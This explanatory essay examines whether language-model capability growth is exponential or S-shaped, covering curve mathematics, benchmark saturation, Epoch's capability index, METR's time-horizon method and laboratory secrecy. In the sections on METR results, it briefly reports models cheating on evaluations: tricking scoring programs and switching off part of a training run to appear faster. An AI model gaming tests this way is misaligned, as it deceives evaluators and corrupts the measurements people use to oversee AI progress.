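# Is language-model progress exponential or early on an S-curve, and what does unpublished research hide?

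## The question and the basic terms

Language models are computer programs that generate text. The strongest, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, also write software, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their abilities have grown quickly since about 2019, and researchers disagree over how that growth will continue. Some call it exponential, which means ability multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Others expect an S-curve, which climbs ever more steeply at first, then gradually levels off.

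The early part of an S-curve is nearly exponential, so a chart that shows exponential growth up to today fits both answers. Even people who expect the growth to last accept that it must end. Scott Alexander, for example, makes fun of premature predictions of a slowdown in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve), but he grants that every such process eventually meets a physical or practical limit. The dispute is over the location of the inflection point, where an S-curve stops getting steeper. On the standard S-curve, the ceiling is 256 times higher if the inflection point is ten doublings above today's level than if it is two doublings above.

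The public evidence for locating that point is also incomplete, because the few companies that build the strongest models publish only part of what they know about them.

### The growth curves

Exponential growth follows the formula y = a·exp(rt), where y is the quantity at time t, a is its starting value, r is the growth rate, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The quantity always grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so the time it takes to double is constant. This doubling time is 0.693 divided by r.

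The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, y = K/(1 + exp(-r(t - t0))), where K is the ceiling, t0 is the time of the inflection point, and r is the growth rate in the early phase. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised it between 1838 and 1847 to describe populations that run short of food or space. He multiplied the growth rate of an exponential by the factor (1 - y/K). While y is tiny compared with K, this factor is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches K, the factor approaches zero and growth slows to a stop. The total number of cases in an epidemic, one of Alexander's examples, roughly follows this curve because fewer and fewer people are left to infect.

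Suppose a score starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, so r is 0.693. The table shows its growth on an exponential curve and on two logistic curves with different ceilings.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,025, inflection in year 10 | S-curve, ceiling 16,385, inflection in year 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
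| 8 | 256 | 205 | 252 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 513 | 964 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 820 | 3,277 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 965 | 8,193 |

In year 6 the lower S-curve is about 6 percent below the exponential. An observer with a measurement error of 10 percent could not tell the three curves apart then, even though one S-curve's ceiling is sixteen times the other's and the exponential has no ceiling. The lower S-curve is 20 percent below the exponential by year 8 and 50 percent below it by year 10.

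The example also shows why "slowing down" is ambiguous. On an S-curve, the doubling time lengthens from the start, imperceptibly at first, and is twice its original length by the inflection point. The yearly gain in points, however, keeps rising until the inflection point and then falls. On the lower S-curve, the score gains 137 points between years 8 and 9, 171 in each of the two years around the inflection point, and then 137 again.

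In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps getting shorter. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, y = b/(T - t), where b is a constant and T is the date at which the formula gives infinity. With b and T both set to 10, the quantity starts at 1, reaches 2 after five years, 4 after another two and a half, and 8 after another year and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The percentage growth rate rises with the quantity, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant. No real quantity can reach infinity, so a hyperbola can describe growth only for a limited period before some constraint slows it. Milder superexponential curves have shrinking doubling times but no date of infinity, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests several of them alongside the hyperbola.

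Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor. On these charts, exponential growth appears as a straight line, superexponential growth bends upward, and a logistic curve bends downward.

### How developers build and improve a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers train it on examples instead of writing rules of grammar or arithmetic into it. They measure its errors, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce those errors.

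In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model goes through an immense collection of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict each next fragment from the ones before. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

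Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task and receives a reward for a good result or a penalty for a bad one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's connections to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Human raters can judge the results. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the model can practise on far more problems than people could mark.

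Since the autumn of 2024, when OpenAI released the first version of its o1 model, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, writing out intermediate steps, splitting the problem into parts and comparing possible solutions. This uses compute each time the model runs, in addition to the compute used in training. The same model can score higher when its operator lets it work for longer, so a statement about what a model can do is incomplete unless it specifies the compute available. Developers can also improve their models by finding methods that reach a given ability with less compute, a gain researchers call algorithmic efficiency.

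Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One benchmark might consist of graduate-level science questions and another of faults in real software that the model has to repair. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model may have memorised the answers during training, and that good results under controlled conditions often overstate how useful a system is in real work. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, point out that a percentage of correct answers has an upper bound, so it cannot show whether growth is exponential. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models (the most capable ones at a given date), avoids this bound by estimating how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time.

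### The main positions

Outside the industry, people mostly argue about whether AI has reached a plateau. Benjamin Todd observes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the argument in Silicon Valley is between exponential and superexponential growth. Most views fall into four positions.

METR argued in its 2025 study of task length that growth continues at a steady exponential rate. In his newsletter Noahpinion, Noah Smith also describes improvement as steady and rapid. Ramez Naam, in a guest post there, found no sign of acceleration yet.

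**Growth is accelerating because AI now helps to build AI.** METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes this about one company, with much uncertainty. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make similar arguments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, raising the possibility of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same.

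**Growth is near or past its inflection point.** Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argue that this hypothesis fits the task-length data at least as well as METR's exponential. They present it as a test of how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

We cannot tell from the data whether progress is exponential or early on an S-curve. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate, and they find little agreement among experts on which is most likely. Todd thinks it is too early to say whether progress has begun to accelerate.

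These positions overlap more than their labels suggest. Ge and colleagues concede that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a plateau, so they add a theory of how successive techniques combine. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, believes that progress has sped up, but it links the change to the arrival of reasoning models and does not claim that AI is improving itself. Progress could also be accelerating today and still reach an inflection point in a few years, since even a superexponential process must meet a limit.

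Whether progress accelerates depends partly on two opposing forces in research. Better AI may make researchers faster, which would raise the growth rate r. But the easiest discoveries tend to come first, and if each further improvement takes more effort than the last, r falls. Noahpinion describes a race between how quickly ideas become harder to find and how quickly AI becomes better at finding them. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas expect the growing difficulty to matter a lot, and they doubt that a runaway feedback loop is likely. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where results can be checked and a tireless machine can make many discoveries that people overlooked. If the two forces balanced, progress would be plainly exponential, so a steady trend doesn't prove that AI contributes nothing to its own development.

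Alexander proposes a rule of thumb for people who do not trust any such theory. Someone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. For AI, that would mean several more years. Under this rule, the burden of argument falls on those who predict an imminent end. The forecast depends on when the trend is taken to have started, and Alexander admits that the usual date of 2019 is somewhat arbitrary.

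### Why outsiders depend on the laboratories

Fitting one of these curves requires knowing how capable each model is, when it reached that level, and how much compute, data and research went into it. The companies control access to all of this information. Outsiders can test a model only after its developer lets them use it, so public charts normally plot models by release date, which may be well after the laboratory first had the ability. Companies also have no general duty to report a large training run with disappointing results, although such a failure might be the earliest sign of a ceiling.

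Bengio and colleagues list this lack of information among the main gaps in the evidence. A few developers are very open about their methods, but the public knows little about how companies build most of the advanced models, and least about systems that companies use only internally. Some of the secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the AI companies.

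Outside evaluation solves only part of the problem. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for its November 2026 assessment, and METR was free to draw its own conclusions. But Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published text, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that outside observers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading laboratories, and he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

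A forecaster would most like to have that missing account. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can estimate when growth will slow before the case numbers show it. Astral Codex Ten recommends understanding the process behind any trend in this way. The people who best understand that process for language models work for the companies that build them.

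## How capability is measured, and how the scale shapes the curve

Researchers cannot count a language model's ability the way epidemiologists count cases, so they infer it from test results. Their choice of score can make the same progress look like a straight line, an S-curve or an exponential.

### One improvement on several scales

An imaginary model's ability rises by one unit per period, from -3 to 3. Its makers give it an easy test with a difficulty of -3, a medium test with a difficulty of 0 and a hard test with a difficulty of 3. The share of correct answers on each test is 1/(1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty))), the logistic formula again, so the model gets half the answers right when its ability equals the test's difficulty. The makers also record the length of the longest task the model can handle, in minutes of human work, which doubles with each unit of ability.

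| Ability | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 50% | 5% | 0.2% | 1 min |
| -2 | 73% | 12% | 0.7% | 2 min |
| -1 | 88% | 27% | 1.8% | 4 min |
| 0 | 95% | 50% | 5% | 8 min |
| 1 | 98% | 73% | 12% | 16 min |
| 2 | 99% | 88% | 27% | 32 min |
| 3 | 99.8% | 95% | 50% | 64 min |

Scores on the medium test follow a full S-curve, with gains of 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. Scores on the easy test seem to plateau halfway through. Scores on the hard test multiply by at least 2.5 at each of the first four steps, which looks exponential, and task length does grow exponentially. An analyst with only the easy test would report a stall while one with only the hard test reported a take-off, and both would have read their scores correctly. Their reports would differ because each test converts ability into a score differently, and with real models nobody can directly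 observe the ability shown in the first column.

### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so a curve that flattens near the top is not evidence of a ceiling on ability. When models get nearly everything right, researchers call the benchmark saturated, and someone writes a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves no way to draw a long trend line. The tests needed to challenge models a few years from now don't exist yet.

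Saturation also makes a test less precise. In the example above, a rise in ability from 0 to 1 adds 23 points on the medium test, while a rise from 3 to 4 adds only about 3. If the test has 100 questions, luck typically moves the difference between two such high scores by about 2.5 points, so an improvement that was obvious in the middle of the scale is hard to distinguish from chance at the top.

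OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, caused this problem for Think Fast, a set of 37 benchmarks covering work that models do without writing out intermediate reasoning (called chain of thought, or CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored 98 percent or more on ten of the benchmarks, whereas the earlier GPT-5.5 had reached that level on four. The usual logistic curve no longer fit the data, and the post could only place Astra's result, expressed as human working time, between 8 minutes and an hour.

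### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers can join an old test to a new one if some models have taken both. Epoch AI does this on a large scale for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model. The method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the ability of examinees and the difficulty of questions at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, gives the formula as

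score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m - D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that is steep when the benchmark's questions are all of similar difficulty. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function used in the table, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

An example with every slope set to 1 shows how the linking works. Model B scores 88 percent on an old benchmark, which puts it two units above that benchmark's difficulty. It scores only 27 percent on a new benchmark, which puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the new benchmark must be three units harder than the old one. Model C was never tested on the old benchmark but scores 73 percent on the new one. C is therefore one unit above the new benchmark's difficulty and two units above B. Epoch estimates all the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties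 and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores.

The resulting scores have no built-in zero or unit. Epoch fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains in an appendix. Calling GPT-5 "15 percent more capable" would therefore be meaningless, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. For some purposes, the choice of zero and unit doesn't matter. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) fits a similar scale to track what buyers pay for AI of a given quality, and its price index is the same whichever zero and unit are used. Linking older models with newer ones is more difficult. Only ten benchmarks in that study were good enough to do this, partly because others no longer separated the recent models from each other.

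*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that no single number captures what a model can do, but uses one for simplicity. It justifies this by pointing out that the results agree with expert opinion and with earlier estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic calculates an internal version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures tasks by how long they take people, which can put easy and hard tests on the same scale without a chain of overlapping scores to link them. For almost any kind of task, one that takes a person an hour is presumably harder than one that takes a minute.

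Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the measurement that METR used for most of 2026, is based on 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest are single steps of a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds. Some of the longest come from RE-Bench, a set of research problems designed for experts who have eight hours to work on them.

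METR then pays software engineers to make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR combines the times of the successful attempts into a geometric mean, a kind of average that one very slow worker has little effect on. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR has no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model attempts the same tasks several times on its own, and the time it takes does not count.

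Finally, METR fits a curve for each model separately:

log(p/(1 - p)) = a - b · log2(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, so p/(1 - p) is the odds of success. The constant a reflects how strong the model is, and b reflects how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. This is logistic regression, and the formula is nearly the same as Epoch's, except that it uses the logarithm of human time instead of a benchmark's difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, so the left side is zero and log2(t) = a/b. At 80%, the odds are four to one, so the left side is 1.386 and log2(t) = (a - 1.386)/b.

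*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports from METR's figures that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes. These two horizons imply a b of about 0.95, which means that each doubling of task length divided the model's odds of success by 2.6. Its chance of completing a task of nearly two hours was therefore about 28%. If the same curve held at high reliability, the model would have been 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about two minutes.

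The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. When METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, some commentators said the model had broken the chart. Marcus replied that it did so only at 50 percent success, which he considers a low bar for systems whose main weakness is reliability. At 80 percent success, the same model managed about four hours.

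Marcus is right about the level, but a stricter standard need not change the growth rate. If b is the same for every model, raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent divides every horizon by the same factor, which lowers the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Nguyen and Fithian found that a fit with one shared b predicted unseen results better than METR's separate values on nearly every measure they tried. The factor was 2.75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and at least 4 for Mythos Preview, so the 80 percent horizon may have grown somewhat more slowly than the 50 percent horizon, although the Mythos Preview figure is based on very few long tasks.

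Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, a rule of thumb that Naam uses to compare forecasts in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. By this rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would correspond to four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long. The same progress can therefore look steady on an ECI chart and like rapid acceleration on a horizon chart, because equal steps on the first correspond to doublings on the second. The rule is less reliable beyond the range in which METR has data. Todd used the AECI to estimate that the best available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but METR's 228 tasks offered almost no check at that length.

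### Where the time horizon is weak

The human timings are the least reliable input. METR treats each one as exact, even when it rests on a few attempts or an expert's guess, and ignores the attempts that failed. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If all the timings were off by as much as individual workers typically differ from each other, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. The growth rate would be affected if METR's strongest engineers tended to get the hardest tasks, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. The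 data needed to test for this are not public.

Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On a chart, models moving through that range appear to improve unusually fast.

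METR ran short of long tasks. It considers readings above 16 hours unreliable on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, because a model that solves nearly everything has too few failures to show the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Results also depend on how METR treats cheating. In June 2026 it gave three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and called none of them robust. For example, a model might attempt a long task ten times, solve it honestly three times, trick the scoring program three times and fail four times. Its success rate would be 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 43 percent if the evaluator discards those runs, and 60 percent if cheating counts as success, so only the last rule would put it above 50 percent.

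Changes to the task set also complicate measurement. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some older ones were no longer available. The new values mostly fell within the earlier margins of error, but the long-term trend now combines results from two versions. METR also says on the chart's web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases because staff time is limited.

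On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about one working week. The human completion times for the longest tasks are estimates, so the upper part of the chart probably depends on expert judgement even more than before.

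### Whether capability has a natural unit

Some critics think these repairs miss a deeper problem. Calling growth exponential requires a scale with a true zero, so that "twice as much" has a meaning. Saying that growth is speeding up or slowing down requires at least equal intervals, so that one unit is the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Test results guarantee only a ranking of models, and any stretching or squeezing of the scale that preserves the ranking fits the results equally well.

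The spacing between models on the ECI comes from the logistic function in its formula, which statisticians use largely by convention. Another S-shaped function might fit the benchmark scores equally well and space the models differently, although the broad picture would barely change.

Time horizons do have a true zero and a real unit, but the unit measures the length of tasks rather than the ability of models. The time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. A multiplication that takes an adult a second might take a child a minute, and a problem from a doctoral exam might take that adult weeks, yet few people would say the adult is thousands of times worse at mathematics than a doctoral student. If time does grow exponentially with difficulty, a model whose ability rises in a straight line will show an exponential horizon, as in the last column of the table. Treating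 minutes as ability also leads to strange results. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719, which would mean that one update added more ability than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

The argument is right that neither chart can show the "true" shape of progress, and that the question of whether intelligence itself is growing exponentially has no answer. But several useful claims still hold.

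Changing the scale doesn't affect claims about order. If one developer's models take eight months to go from 130 to 150 on the ECI and a rival's take twelve, the first developer was faster over that range, however the scale is redrawn. The same is true of a claim that one company reached a given score six months after another.

A sudden change of pace also appears on any other scale, if the scale is smooth. Let x be a model's score and g(x) the same score on a redrawn scale. By the chain rule, the speed on the new scale is g'(x) times the speed on the old one. Just before and just after a sudden change, x is practically the same, so g'(x) is too, and the ratio of the two speeds is the same on both scales. If progress abruptly doubles its pace on one smooth scale, it does so on all of them. A gradual bend may not appear on the new scale, because x changes during the bend and g'(x) changes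 with it.

The scales are not perfectly smooth. METR's chart has a join between the very short tasks and the longer ones, as well as the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found. Many of the benchmarks added to the ECI from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of the reasoning models that arrived in 2024. Both measures could therefore exaggerate the speed-up around then for similar reasons, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Comparisons are safer within a period when the tests stayed the same. Even METR's estimate that Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as one further down.

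Forecasts of concrete events can be checked without agreeing on how to measure capability. METR's original study predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, and anyone can check that in 2030. A smaller forecast has already failed. Think Fast used data up to April 2026 to predict that models would pass 7 minutes without written reasoning by 2028, but the same researchers estimated that GPT-6 Astra had passed that mark within months. Their range of 8 minutes to an hour is too wide to support any growth curve, but all of it is above 7 minutes, so the forecast was too slow.

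Other researchers look for a unit with a practical meaning. METR has proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI model achieve the same improvement on the same project. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each one-percent gain in speed. Working alone, the AI models reached expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, compared with roughly $250,000 of human effort in the whole contest. Several tried to cheat, for example by switching off part of the training just before the finish. The measure has no upper limit and counts partial progress. So far it covers one project and none of the models released since the summer of 2026, and the human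 cost is very uncertain.

Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time as a possible measure of progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when predicting the next fragment of text, the task on which it is first trained. A perplexity of 10 means the model does about as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is exact and has a fixed meaning, but nobody knows how much a given drop in it adds to a model's ability to do research or write software.

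### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's original tasks all have to be ones a program can mark, which rules out most of what makes a job difficult. The instructions are complete, success is clearly defined, and the work doesn't require consulting colleagues. METR scored its longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas METR would give writing a good research paper between 9 and 15, as Second Thoughts notes. Such tests also favour the models, because they practise mostly on checkable problems during reinforcement learning.

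For its November update, METR tested models on some work of the other kind. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's account gives no earlier results for either task, so it is unclear whether models are catching up on either.

Data from inside two companies give a more direct comparison. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' success rates on its researchers' own tasks, sorted by task length, for each month from January to July. Google released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model, and OpenAI extended its series in November using a revised method. Naam estimates from these figures that the models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The ECI rule of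 thumb would predict horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to account for failures that the models did not cause. These happened because researchers had set ambiguous or impossible tasks or because the software tools the models relied on had broken. He says that different assumptions about these cases change the number but not his conclusions.

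The gaps may also partly reflect whose working time is measured. METR's times come from skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and a specialist who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. If the companies' task lengths reflect how quickly their own specialists work, a "16-minute" task at OpenAI could take more than two hours on METR's scale. A full tenfold correction would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Naam mentions the tenfold difference and stresses that the gaps are much larger, but the remaining factor of three or four is only about two doublings.

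A constant gap would push the forecast dates back without changing the shape of the curve. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is growing. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly between June and October than it would have under METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress. If he is right, benchmark charts overstate the growth rate as well as the level. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI's tasks are not a fixed test. As researchers see the models improve, they will probably give them harder and vaguer tasks of the same nominal length, which would hold the success rate down.

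To separate that effect from a real slowdown, researchers would have to give each new model the same sample of real tasks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a sample. METR found that progress had sped up at Anthropic, which has released less detail about its internal tasks than OpenAI has.

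## Telling an exponential from an S-curve in the task-length data

METR's time horizons have risen along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart, which could be an exponential or the start of an S-curve. An S-curve eventually falls below its early exponential trend, but the data can show this only if the gap is large enough relative to METR's measurement errors.

### How far an S-curve falls behind

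Let E be the exponential that a logistic curve follows at the start, continued without limit, so that E = K·exp(r(t - t0)). Multiplying the top and bottom of the logistic formula by exp(r(t - t0)) gives

y = E/(1 + E/K)

At the inflection point, where the S-curve stops getting steeper, E equals K, so y is E/2. The exponential passed that value one doubling time earlier, so the S-curve is only one doubling time behind. The same formula can be written as y/E = 1 - y/K, which means the S-curve's percentage shortfall from the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. For example, at 10 percent of the ceiling, the S-curve is 10 percent below the exponential.

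In January 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95 percent interval of 170 to 729 minutes. If the model had been at the inflection point of an S-curve, an exponential matching that curve's early growth would have reached 640 minutes. That is also inside the interval, so the measurement fits both curves.

The table shows how such errors affect an estimate of the ceiling when the true ceiling is 100 and the early exponential is known exactly. Each range gives the lowest and highest ceilings an analyst could infer from a single measurement.

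| Share of ceiling reached | Measurement off by up to 10 percent | Measurement off by up to a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47 to 1,100 | 9 to no ceiling |
| 25% | 69 to 157 | 20 to no ceiling |
| 50% | 82 to 122 | 33 to no ceiling |
| 75% | 87 to 114 | 43 to 300 |
| 90% | 89 to 111 | 47 to 225 |

"No ceiling" means that the measurement could lie on or above the exponential. With errors of 10 percent, an analyst would have a usable estimate of the ceiling once the curve was a quarter of the way up to it. METR's errors for the strongest models are closer to a factor of two, so even a measurement taken at the inflection point can't by itself rule out unlimited growth.

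Combining many models would narrow these ranges if their errors were independent, but all the models attempt the same tasks. If the longest tasks happen to suit AI, the horizons of all the strong models come out too long. The shared tasks make it easier to rank models, since a lucky choice of tasks helps all of them. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's test can't separate GPT-4 from the obviously stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet because their intervals overlap, but the intervals probably exaggerate the uncertainty in that comparison. The post's wider complaint, that the chart shows a trend over years but not over months, is harder to answer.

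A close fit to a straight line doesn't rule out an S-curve. METR's original exponential had an R² of 0.98, so the line accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. A straight line fits the logarithms of the S-curve in the earlier example, which has a ceiling of 1,025, even more closely, with an R² of 0.996 from year 0 to the inflection in year 10. The fitted doubling time is 1.09 years, compared with a true initial value of one year.

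The two curves become easy to tell apart fairly soon after the inflection point. After n further doubling times, the exponential is 1 + 2^n times as high as the S-curve, which is three times after one doubling time, five after two and nine after three. If the doubling time is four months, the gap is ninefold after a year, too large to be mistaken for error in METR's measurements. The data can therefore reveal an inflection point a year in the past, but they contain very little information about one in the future. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its chart, which is that small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available. It also says it has seen no sign of the growth slowing.

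### METR's doubling times

The doubling time depends heavily on the year the fit begins. METR published these doubling times for the 50% horizon when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1. The last column gives the equivalent growth per year.

| Models released | Original task set | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
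| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The rows differ mainly because horizons grew more slowly in the early years, and a line fitted from 2019 averages the slow and fast years. The data therefore bend upward on a logarithmic chart, but they could still level off later.

The columns differ because METR changed the tasks. Its estimates fell by 35 and 57 percent for two early versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5 and 11 percent for Opus 4.5. Lower early estimates and higher later ones make the line steeper, even though the models are the same. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the average doubling time was about five and a half months on the old figures and about five on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and considers them better overall. The fit from 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old values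 for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning those models.

Fits over short periods also rest on few models. Only 11 of the models in Time Horizon 1.1 were state of the art when they came out. METR gives an uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024. Adding models released over the following months barely changed the longer fits. A chart by Dror Poleg, with data to April 2026, shows METR's doubling times as about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

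At the three Time Horizon 1.1 rates, a 5-hour horizon would reach 160 hours in 2.7, 1.8 or 1.2 years. The choice of starting year can thus move a forecast by a year and a half, even among forecasts that all assume exponential growth.

### How much the analysis can bend the line

In March 2026, METR (2026) examined how much its modelling choices could change the results. It had just corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of older models by less. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model on the chart, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but few tasks were long enough to estimate its success curve precisely.

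One experiment in the post shows how indirect the measurement is. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few real failures there had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks.

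Fitting other reasonable curve shapes changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut its 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, although it changed most other models' horizons by only 5 to 10 percent. Nearly all of that drop came from the RE-Bench research problems. Opus 4.6 solved four of them in at least 86 percent of its attempts, compared with 0 to 50 percent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

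Errors in the human timings probably also inflate the strongest models' time horizons, because many of the longest recorded task times are likely too long. METR's rough correction would lower these models' 50% horizons by about 30 percent, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

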